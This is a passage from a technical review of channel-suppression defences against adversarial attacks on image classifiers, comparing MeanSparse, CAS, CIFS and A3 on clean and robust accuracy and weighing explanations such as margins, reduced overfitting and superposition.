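For example, with γ = 0.02 and λ = 1, the threshold is 0.2. If a channel's mean is 0.5, replacing a value of 0.6 with the mean would add a penalty of 0.005, which is less than γ, so the value becomes 0.5. Replacing a value of 0.9 would add a penalty of 0.08, which is more than γ, so it stays at 0.9.

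One threshold for all channels would erase the quiet ones and leave the loud ones untouched. MeanSparse therefore gives each channel $k$ its own band, whose half-width is a multiple α of the channel's standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$u_k = \begin{cases}\mu_k & \text{if } |a_k-\mu_k| \le \alpha\sigma_k\\ a_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The single setting α replaces γ and λ. A wider band removes more information and eventually lowers clean accuracy.

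MeanSparse suppresses activations in a different sense from CAS or k-winners-take-all. It pulls values towards the channel's average, which may be far from zero, and leaves strong activations unchanged. It can still affect the rarely active channels that Bai and colleagues call redundant. Suppose a channel is at 0 for 95% of images and at 1 for the rest, so its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.22. With α = 0.25, the operator replaces any value between just below 0 and about 0.104 with the mean. An attack that raises the channel from 0 to 0.10 therefore has no effect, since the output is 0.05 either way, but a rise to 0.11 passes through in full.

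A developer adds the operator to a network after training. The operator's output is constant inside the band, so during training no gradient would pass through those values to the earlier layers. The means and standard deviations would also keep changing with the weights. Once training ends they are fixed, so the developer can measure them on the training images and then choose α without updating any weights.

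### MeanSparse under an adapted attack

The operator's gradient is zero inside the band, which rules out training with it and also hampers AutoAttack. FAB and both versions of Auto-PGD need gradients, and they get none from perturbations that stay inside the band. Values outside the band still pass gradients, so the network's overall gradient is non-zero, and an attack can appear to run normally while missing many useful directions.

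On its release, MeanSparse set AutoAttack records on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, where it raised the best score from 59.56% to 62.12%. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gives the attacker a usable gradient, wipes out the CIFAR-10 gain, and RobustBench lists a similar result for CIFAR-100:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original network | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
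| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, original network | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The adapted attack removes the whole gain on both datasets. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the MeanSparse networks second for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each behind the same network without the operator.

The small remaining deficits, 0.6 and 0.4 points, do not show that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because the networks with MeanSparse faced an additional attack, and any extra attack tends to find a few more adversarial examples. The loss of the gain is much clearer, because it is over two points on each dataset and comes from changing only how the attack computes its gradients.

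The ImageNet result also needs to be tested with the adapted attack. That attack took 2.53 points off the AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100, and a loss of the same size on ImageNet would erase almost all of the 2.56-point gain.

MeanSparse does not change any weights, so any real gain must come from perturbations that its operator blocks at test time, whereas A3 helps mainly through training. On both CIFAR datasets, an attacker who knows about the band can apparently push enough activations outside it to make up for the ones it blocks.

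## How does suppression strength affect clean accuracy?

Stronger suppression does not steadily lower clean accuracy while raising robustness. In CIFS, clean and robust accuracy peak at the same setting and fall on either side of it. In MeanSparse, widening the blocked band lowers clean accuracy only slightly at first, then much more. For CAS, there seems to be no published sweep that includes clean accuracy, and research groups disagree about whether the module raises or lowers it.

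### Different meanings of strength

In CAS and CIFS, suppression strength usually means β, the weight of the auxiliary loss, which affects channel damping only indirectly. The mask's sharpness controls damping more directly. In the earlier softmax example, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 would change the multipliers from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.73 and 0.27, and lowering it to 0.5 would reduce the weaker channel's multiplier to almost zero. Yan and colleagues tested only one setting of each mask function, so their results do not show how sharpness affects clean accuracy.

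Gonçalves and colleagues multiplied the attenuated or amplified output of A3 by a constant, and robust accuracy fell whichever way they changed it. A constant scales every channel equally, so this test gives little evidence about how strongly to damp some channels relative to others. When they added a second A3 module after block 3 of ResNet-18, alongside the one after block 4, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 84.37% to 71.13% and AutoAttack accuracy from 47.28% to 36.87%.

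### Varying β in CAS

Bai and colleagues placed one CAS module after block 4 of ResNet-18 and trained it with β at 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, using plain adversarial training (AT) as the β = 0 baseline. Robust accuracy generally rises with β, with the largest gains under the CW attack. They again attribute this to wider margins. Their plot omits clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether raising β lowers it.

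The rise is also weak evidence of greater robustness. The sweep predates Yan and colleagues' tests of attacks that could concentrate on one module, and it includes no attack on the module alone. In their main tests, Bai and colleagues weighted the two losses in the attack as they had in training. If they did the same in the sweep, a higher β also shifted the attack towards the module. Their CW attack was weaker when it targeted the module, so part of the rise under CW could come from a weaker attack.

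### Varying β in CIFS

Yan and colleagues report clean accuracy as well. Their loss gives the final prediction a share of 1/(1+β) and divides the rest between the two auxiliary classifiers:

| β | Final prediction's share of the loss | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, no module | 100% | 84.56 | 46.62 | 44.72 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 75.22 | 48.10 | 46.28 |
| 1 | 50% | 82.34 | 50.50 | 48.35 |
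| 2 | 33% | 83.86 | 51.23 | 48.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 82.97 | 49.34 | 47.10 |
| 100 | 1% | 75.41 | 45.00 | 43.12 |

Clean accuracy drops at both low and high β, for different reasons. At β = 0.1, the auxiliary classifiers have little influence on training and make unreliable predictions, so the module often keeps the wrong channels. The later layers may be badly prepared for these errors, because the true label corrects the mask in training but not at test time, even for a clean image. Clean accuracy is nine points below the 84.56% of AT, which suggests that a low β does not mean weak suppression.

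At β = 100, the auxiliary predictions dominate training, and the final prediction, which users rely on, becomes unreliable. The network then performs worse than plain AT on every measure in the table.

Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-100 both peak between these extremes, at β = 2, so choosing among the five tested values involves no trade-off between them. Raising β from 0.1 to 2 adds 8.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points under PGD-100. Raising it from 2 to 100 lowers them by 8.5 and 5.6 points, respectively. The exact position of the peak is less certain, since Yan and colleagues tested no values between 2 and 10 and report no repeated runs or AutoAttack scores for the sweep.

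β values are not directly comparable between CAS and CIFS, because CAS keeps the weight of the final prediction's loss at 1 however large β becomes, while in CIFS that weight falls to 0.09 at β = 10. This may be one reason why clean accuracy does not decline at high β in the CAS sweep.

### Varying the width of the band in MeanSparse

MeanSparse replaces activations close to a channel's average with that average, and α sets how close they must be. A developer can change α without retraining, so random differences between training runs cannot affect comparisons between α values. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report results in *MeanSparse* for adversarially trained networks including ResNet-18 and two large convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-L and RaWideResNet. They attack all three with Auto-PGD, using both of its losses for ResNet-18 and only cross-entropy for the other two.

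| α | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: clean (%) | Attacked (%) | ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet: clean (%) | Attacked (%) | RaWideResNet, ImageNet: clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 84.59 | 49.12 | 78.02 | 60.28 | 73.58 | 52.24 |
| 0.20 | 84.32 | 50.37 | 78.04 | 60.88 | 73.28 | 53.78 |
| 0.25 | 84.18 | 50.80 | 77.94 | 61.12 | 72.82 | 53.92 |
| 0.30 | 83.95 | 51.13 | 77.96 | 61.48 | 72.36 | 53.86 |
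| 0.35 | 83.51 | 51.36 | 77.74 | 61.54 | 71.74 | 52.92 |
| 0.40 | 82.85 | 51.25 | 77.56 | 61.84 | 69.90 | 51.68 |

Up to α = 0.20, clean accuracy changes by at most 0.3 points. Amini and colleagues conclude that the network makes little use of small variations around the average, although attackers can exploit them. Wider bands reduce clean accuracy more, by an amount that depends on the network. At α = 0.50, ConvNeXt-L still has 76.90% clean accuracy and its highest score under attack, 62.32%, while RaWideResNet has dropped to 61.78% clean accuracy and 43.06% under attack.

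Suppression also lowers accuracy under weak attacks. With α = 0.35, ResNet-18 has 79.60% accuracy against perturbations of 1/255, compared with 81.10% without the operator. The operator improves accuracy only at perturbations of 5/255 and above.

The clean scores are more trustworthy than the scores under attack, because the operator blocks gradients inside the band. Amini and colleagues tried an adapted attack with an extra penalty on changes to features inside the band. At α = 0.20, it lowered accuracy only from 53.89% under ordinary PGD-50 to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% of the network without the operator. But the penalty also discourages the attacker from pushing a feature far enough to leave the band, which is how a perturbation gets through, and it does not restore the missing gradient. The BPDA attack supplies a gradient, and it removed the gains of larger MeanSparse networks on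 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The Square attack, which needs no gradients, provides some evidence that the gain in robustness is real. Under this attack, ResNet-18's accuracy rises from 57.37% without the operator to 61.52% at α = 0.35. However, Square is much weaker than Auto-PGD on this network, and its random search also gets less feedback where the operator keeps features constant. Nobody seems to have published a BPDA test across the range of α, so the loss of clean accuracy is much better established than the gain in robustness.

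### Conflicting results for CAS

Three groups trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AT, and they disagree about the effect of CAS on clean accuracy:

| | Without CAS (%) | With CAS (%) | Epochs | Weight decay | CAS modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 84.27 | 86.79 | 200 | 0.0002 | one, after block 4 |
| Yan and colleagues | 84.56 | 86.73 | 120 | 0.0002 | two, after the last two residual blocks |
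| Gonçalves and colleagues | 85.04 | 82.45 | 100 | 0.0005 | not stated |

The baselines differ by at most 0.8 points, so the conflict is about the networks with CAS, which differ by up to 4.3 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because CAS lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 points in all 18 settings that Gonçalves and colleagues tested.

The choice of checkpoint does not explain the conflict. Gonçalves and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they used, but in the other two papers CAS raises clean accuracy by at least two points at both the best and the last checkpoint.

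Weight decay is a more promising explanation, because it limits the size of the weights that CAS uses as multipliers. But it cannot fully explain the difference in results, because two studies found opposite effects with the same network, WideResNet-34-10, and the same higher weight decay of 0.0005. Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised clean accuracy at the last checkpoint from 84.23% to 89.06%, while Gonçalves and colleagues measured a fall from 87.57% to 86.43%.

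The position of the modules could also matter. In the original ablation, clean accuracy fell below that of AT whenever a module followed block 3. The retest by Yan and colleagues does not contradict this. They count eight residual blocks in ResNet-18, two in each of its four main blocks, so both of their modules probably sit inside block 4. If Gonçalves and colleagues placed a module earlier, that could explain much of their lower score.

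They used the recommended settings but did not report β. Bai and colleagues report β for WideResNet and VGG16 but not for their main ResNet-18 results, so the recommended value is unclear. In CIFS, a poor choice of β lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

CIFS also has lower clean accuracy in the 2026 comparison than in its original paper (80.62% against 83.86%), which suggests that something in the shared training protocol contributes. Four training runs of the official CAS code, covering each combination of the two weight decays and two module positions, could settle much of the dispute. Until then, the increase is credible for modules near the end of the network, because Yan and colleagues reproduced it while arguing against CAS.

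### Comparing whole curves

Clean accuracy at a single setting says little about a method's merit, because a developer can already exchange clean for robust accuracy without a module. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, reports this exchange for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| TRADES weight | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
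| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

A fair comparison would plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for every suppression strength, alongside the TRADES curve. Suppression is worthwhile only where its points lie above the curve, because there the network is more robust than a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy. Both sets of networks need the same training schedule and a checkpoint chosen on held-out images. The reported robust accuracy should be the lowest measured across AutoAttack and attacks aimed at the suppression module.

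A rough version is possible with published PGD-20 scores. The third column below interpolates between neighbouring TRADES results:

| Network | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | TRADES at equal clean accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.56 | 46.62 | 48.9 | −2.3 |
| AT + CAS, first module attacked | 86.73 | 45.29 | 45.2 | +0.1 |
| AT + CIFS, β = 1 | 82.34 | 50.50 | 50.4 | +0.1 |
| AT + CIFS, β = 2 | 83.86 | 51.23 | 49.6 | +1.6 |
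| AT + CIFS, β = 10 | 82.97 | 49.34 | 50.2 | −0.9 |

CAS falls almost exactly on the TRADES curve, so a developer who wants its higher clean accuracy could get the same result from TRADES with a low weight. CIFS with β = 0.1 or 100 is worse on both measures than TRADES with a weight of 5. Only CIFS with β = 2 is clearly above the curve, and that lead is doubtful because the TRADES networks trained for 100 epochs and faced a slightly smaller perturbation limit (0.031) than the others. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, TRADES also scored about 0.7 points above this curve and matched CIFS under PGD-100.

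The AutoAttack results of Gonçalves and colleagues allow a comparison under one protocol, though with only one TRADES weight. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, TRADES alone beats both AT with CAS and AT with CIFS on clean accuracy and under AutoAttack. AT with A3 beats TRADES on both measures, but by less than half a point, so TRADES alone achieves most of the gain that A3 brings to AT. Adding A3 to TRADES looks more useful, since it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

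Comparing operators at equal clean accuracy instead of equal α can also overturn a conclusion about design. Amini and colleagues compared their operator with a version that pulls values towards zero instead of the channel's average. At α = 0.40, the zero version's clean accuracy is three points lower, and they conclude that the channel's own average is important for preserving clean accuracy. But with a narrower band (α = 0.30), the zero version has almost the same clean accuracy as the original at α = 0.40 (82.81% and 82.85%), and it scores higher under Auto-PGD (52.08% against 51.25%).

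No paper on channel suppression seems to have published such curves, but researchers have compared trade-offs for other training methods. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021) traces complete curves for TRADES and another penalty on a two-dimensional toy problem and makes a similar comparison on standard datasets. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) fits a curve through the results of existing methods and measures how far a new method lies above or below it. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses the same measure and also adjusts the trade-off by changing the size of the training perturbations. Changing the perturbation size would be a useful second baseline for suppression methods, because it too requires no module.

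## Why would suppressing channels make a network more robust?

Of the three proposed explanations, reduced overfitting has the best experimental support. Suppressing channels that an attack could use works in theory, but the right channels to suppress depend on the class the network has to predict. Wider margins between classes help only if the network doesn't also become more sensitive. Recent toy-model experiments suggest that adversarial training removes many fragile features without any suppression module.

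### Closing routes in a linear model

A linear model, used here purely as an illustration, shows when removing a channel helps. Suppose a network compares the true class with one rival. Let $w_i$ be the true class's weight for channel $i$ minus the rival's, and let $a_i$ be the channel's activation, which ReLU keeps at zero or above. The true class leads by the margin

$$m = \sum_i w_i a_i.$$

(Margin-based attacks use the same quantity with the opposite sign.) The attacker can shift every activation by up to $\delta$, but not below zero. The strongest attack lowers the channels with positive $w_i$ and raises those with negative $w_i$, which leaves

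$$m_{\text{worst}} = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i \max(a_i-\delta,\,0) \;-\; \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\,(a_i+\delta).$$

Removing a channel always raises the worst-case margin if $w_i$ is negative, but never if $w_i$ is positive, because no term in the first sum is negative.

The table applies this to the four invented channels from the earlier cat-and-dog example, for a picture of a cat and $\delta = 0.5$:

| Channel | $w_i$ ("cat" minus "dog") | Clean activation | Clean contribution | Worst-case contribution | Worst-case margin without it |
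|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 | 2.0 | +1.20 | +0.90 | −1.52 |
| B | +0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
| C | −0.88 | 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.88 | +0.26 |
| D | −0.80 | 0.3 | −0.24 | −0.64 | +0.02 |

With all four channels, the clean margin is 0.52 and the worst-case margin is −0.62, so the attack succeeds. Removing either C or D stops it. Removing B, which clean cat images rarely activate, makes no difference here. On an unusual cat image that activates B at 1.0, removing B would lower the worst-case margin by 0.35, so rare activation alone is a poor reason to suppress a channel.

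For a picture of a dog, all the signs reverse. Suppose a clean image of a dog has activations of 0.5, 0, 2.0 and 0.3. Its margin over "cat" is 1.70, but removing channels C and D would lower it to −0.30, and the network would misclassify the dog as a cat even without an attack. The right channels to suppress therefore depend on the class, which CAS and CIFS have to predict from the attacked image.

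The model also overstates the benefit of suppression because it lets the attacker shift every channel fully at once. In a real network, all the shifts come from the same small pixel changes. If the attacker instead had a fixed total shift to divide among the channels, the best attack would put all of it on C. Removing C would redirect the attack to D, where each unit of shift hurts the true class by 0.80, compared with 0.88 on C.

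### Masks fitted with the true label

An experiment by Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, shows how much a defence could gain from knowing the class. They added noise to the last convolution layer of adversarially trained networks and used the true labels to learn how much noise each channel could tolerate. They called the tolerant channels robust and the others non-robust. They then chose the channels on clean images and passed only one group at a time to the rest of the network. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

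| Accuracy (%) | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.73 | 99.87 | 34.82 |
| PGD | 44.71 | 99.38 | 20.64 |

Kim, Lee and Ro conclude that the robust channels keep their information under attack. But the mask also raises clean accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that it passes the label to the later layers. Similarly, in the linear model, removing every channel with negative $w_i$ prevents the worst-case margin from falling below zero, however large $\delta$ is. Fitting masks to randomly chosen wrong labels would test whether the mask passes on the label. If the network then predicted those labels almost perfectly, the high scores would be weak evidence of robustness.

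When the masks were fitted to attacked images instead, the non-robust channels alone predicted the attacker's class in 93.43% of successful PGD attacks. So most images seem to have a helpful choice of channels, but a deployed defence would have to find it without the label.

### Margins and sensitivity

Bai and colleagues credit the gains of CAS to wider margins. What a margin can guarantee follows from a result that Guo and colleagues borrowed for their 2018 analysis of sparse networks. If $g_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ and $\hat y$ is the predicted class, no perturbation smaller than

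$$r = \min_{k\neq\hat y}\frac{g_{\hat y}(x)-g_k(x)}{L_k}$$

can change the prediction. $L_k$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the difference between the two logits can change as the image changes. (The guarantee applies only within the region around $x$ where this limit holds.) Inflating the logits widens the margins but raises $L_k$ in proportion, so $r$ stays the same. Wider margins are therefore evidence of robustness only alongside a measurement of sensitivity, which Bai and colleagues don't report.

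In the linear model, removing a channel with negative $w_i$ raises the worst-case margin by $|w_i|a_i + |w_i|\delta$. The first term is the increase in the clean margin, and the second is the amount by which the attacker could have lowered the margin through that channel. For channel C, each term is 0.44. Removing a channel that is inactive on the clean image gains only the second term.

An experiment could measure the two parts separately. A researcher would make two copies of one adversarially trained network, then damp the channels with negative weights for the predicted class in the first copy and an equal number of random channels in the second. After rescaling both copies' logits to the same spread, the researcher would measure each copy's clean margin and how far an attack adapted to the damping reduces it. If the first copy had a wider clean margin but the same reduction, that would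 support the margin explanation, while a smaller reduction would support the idea that damping leaves the attack fewer routes. Less overfitting could not explain either result, because both copies share the same training.

Guo and colleagues also argued that sparsity lowers sensitivity. They assume that pruning removes each weight at random with probability $\alpha$, and they bound the expected Lipschitz constant by $c(1-\eta)$, where $c$ depends on the original weights and $\eta$ grows with $\alpha$. Their proof sketch derives $\eta$ from the chance that pruning disables every unit in the last hidden layer. With hundreds of units, this chance is close to zero until pruning is extreme, and a network with that whole layer disabled produces the same output for every image. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect moderate sparsity to help.

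Their experiments are more informative. They repeatedly removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. As with sparse activations, robustness to FGSM and DeepFool rose at first and fell once pruning went too far. They also tested two existing compressed networks on handwritten digits. Removing 98.21% of the weights of LeNet-300-100 raised its accuracy under FGSM from 26.63% to 38.23%, but DeepFool then needed a smaller average perturbation to change its predictions, 1.11 instead of 1.39. LeNet-5, with 99.07% of its weights removed, did worse on both measures. These networks had no adversarial training either.

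### Removing whole channels

Having fewer channels can make a network more sensitive to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few filters hold most of the weight. Suppose a layer has four filters, each with four weights of 1. An attacker who shifts every input by $\delta$ can move each channel by $4\delta$. If the layer instead puts the same total squared weight into one filter, with four weights of 2, the attacker can move that channel twice as far, by $8\delta$. The effect on the prediction also depends on the next layer.

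Barsbey and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that concentrates weight in fewer filters. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a stronger penalty reduced robust accuracy under both ordinary and adversarial training. They then removed whole filters from adversarially trained networks. No pruned network beat the unpruned baseline on clean or robust accuracy at any pruning level. However, networks trained with the penalty withstood pruning better than those trained without it.

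*Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) also warns that removing channels harms performance more than removing individual weights, though the damage depends on the method. When channel pruning halves the computation, an older method called HYDRA harms performance significantly, while the paper's own method preserves much more of it.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to CAS and CIFS, because pruning removes the same filters for every image. But it does count against the simpler claim that having fewer channels makes a network more robust.

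### Less overfitting

Removing single weights during adversarial training clearly reduces robust overfitting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, tested several ways of doing this, including a method they call Flying Bird+. It starts with most weights at zero, then regularly removes the smallest remaining weights and restores those with the largest gradients. It also adjusts the number of weights as training proceeds. Their controls included random pruning and a smaller network with no pruning. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 were:

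| Network | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) | Gap between training and test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 51.10 | 43.61 | 38.82 |
| Flying Bird+, 80% sparse | 51.70 | 47.51 | 23.89 |
| Flying Bird+, 90% sparse | 50.88 | 49.27 | 15.16 |
| Random pruning, 90% sparse | 47.09 | 44.97 | 15.11 |
| Smaller network, as many weights as at 90% | 46.81 | 45.48 | 13.86 |

At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ gains 5.7 points at the last checkpoint and loses 0.2 at the best checkpoint. Under AutoAttack at 80% sparsity, it gains 2.5 points at the last checkpoint and loses 0.4 at the best. CIFS's lead on CIFAR-10 also comes mostly from the last checkpoint.

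Flying Bird+ produces this pattern without identifying which channels an attack exploits. The smaller network has the narrowest gap between training and test accuracy, so reducing capacity is enough to limit overfitting. But its best score is 4.3 points below the full network's, which means the choice of weights still matters for robustness. Chen and colleagues left channel-level sparsity to future work.

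Forgetting parameters during adversarial training can limit overfitting even when they are chosen at random. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) describes a method that randomly forgets a share of the parameters in the later layers. It lowers robust accuracy on the training images from 92% to 69% and narrows the gap to test accuracy from 47.56 to about 12.54 points. A suppression module that disrupts the later layers could have a similar effect even if it picked the wrong channels.

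A researcher could test whether suppression helps by reducing overfitting by training networks with and without it on enough extra images that plain adversarial training no longer loses robustness late in training. If the benefit of suppression disappeared, it had probably come from reduced overfitting. A gain that remained under AutoAttack and attacks on the suppression module would need another explanation.

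### Robust and non-robust features

Adversarial training may already remove what suppression is meant to remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

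$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y f(x')\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that loses its correlation under attack is non-robust.

They tested whether such features carry real information about the classes. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled the image with that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on robust features would misclassify the test images. A network trained on this version still reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

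Non-robust features are by definition useful on clean images, whereas clean images seldom activate the channels that Bai and colleagues call redundant. Removing non-robust features should therefore lower clean accuracy, but removing truly redundant channels should not. One channel can respond to both robust and non-robust features, and damping it weakens both. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training itself as preventing the network from relying on non-robust combinations of features.

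### Superposition

A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small effects into a large change.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the link between superposition and robustness in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. They varied how often each feature was active, because the model tends to store more features when they are rarer. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a temporary improvement when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features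 was twice as large in the non-robust model as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of many rarely active features, on ImageNet versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This resembles the extra channel activity that Bai and colleagues found, although an autoencoder feature is not a channel. The paper lists 2,048 dimensions for the last stage, which is correct for ResNet-50 but not ResNet-18, so it is unclear which network they measured.

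In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* used the same kind of toy model to test which features adversarial training drops. The data had 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

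The design makes this outcome likely. The size of the attack is 10% of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the large features. At the highest sparsity, the attack's size is roughly 0.95, nearly five times the largest possible value of a non-robust feature, so it can swamp any of these features. The paper also claims that the dropped features overlap more with others, but its formula compares the model's 20 dimensions, not its 100 features.

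These studies suggest that adversarial training already removes some fragile features, which weakens the case for adding suppression. They also do not show that a suppression module would remove the rest. Removing a channel takes away a dimension, but the network may pack the same features into the remaining dimensions.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues show why this could be harmful. They trained small linear networks to compress an input and then find the class with the most evidence. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When they added classes but kept the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

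They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, which reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6. The correlation between the attacks' effects on other classes and the overlaps between class directions rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Attacks therefore followed the overlaps more closely, but this correlation doesn't measure whether the networks became less robust. A ResNet-18 with 512 channels also has ample room for ten class directions, so damping some channels won't necessarily make those directions overlap more.

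A direct test would be to train ResNet-18 adversarially with and without suppression, then use sparse autoencoders to compare how many features each network stores and how much those features overlap. If suppression left fewer fragile features without increasing the overlap, and AutoAttack accuracy rose at the best checkpoint, suppression would have a benefit beyond that of adversarial training alone. If both networks stored the same features, adversarial training would have left little for the suppression module to remove.
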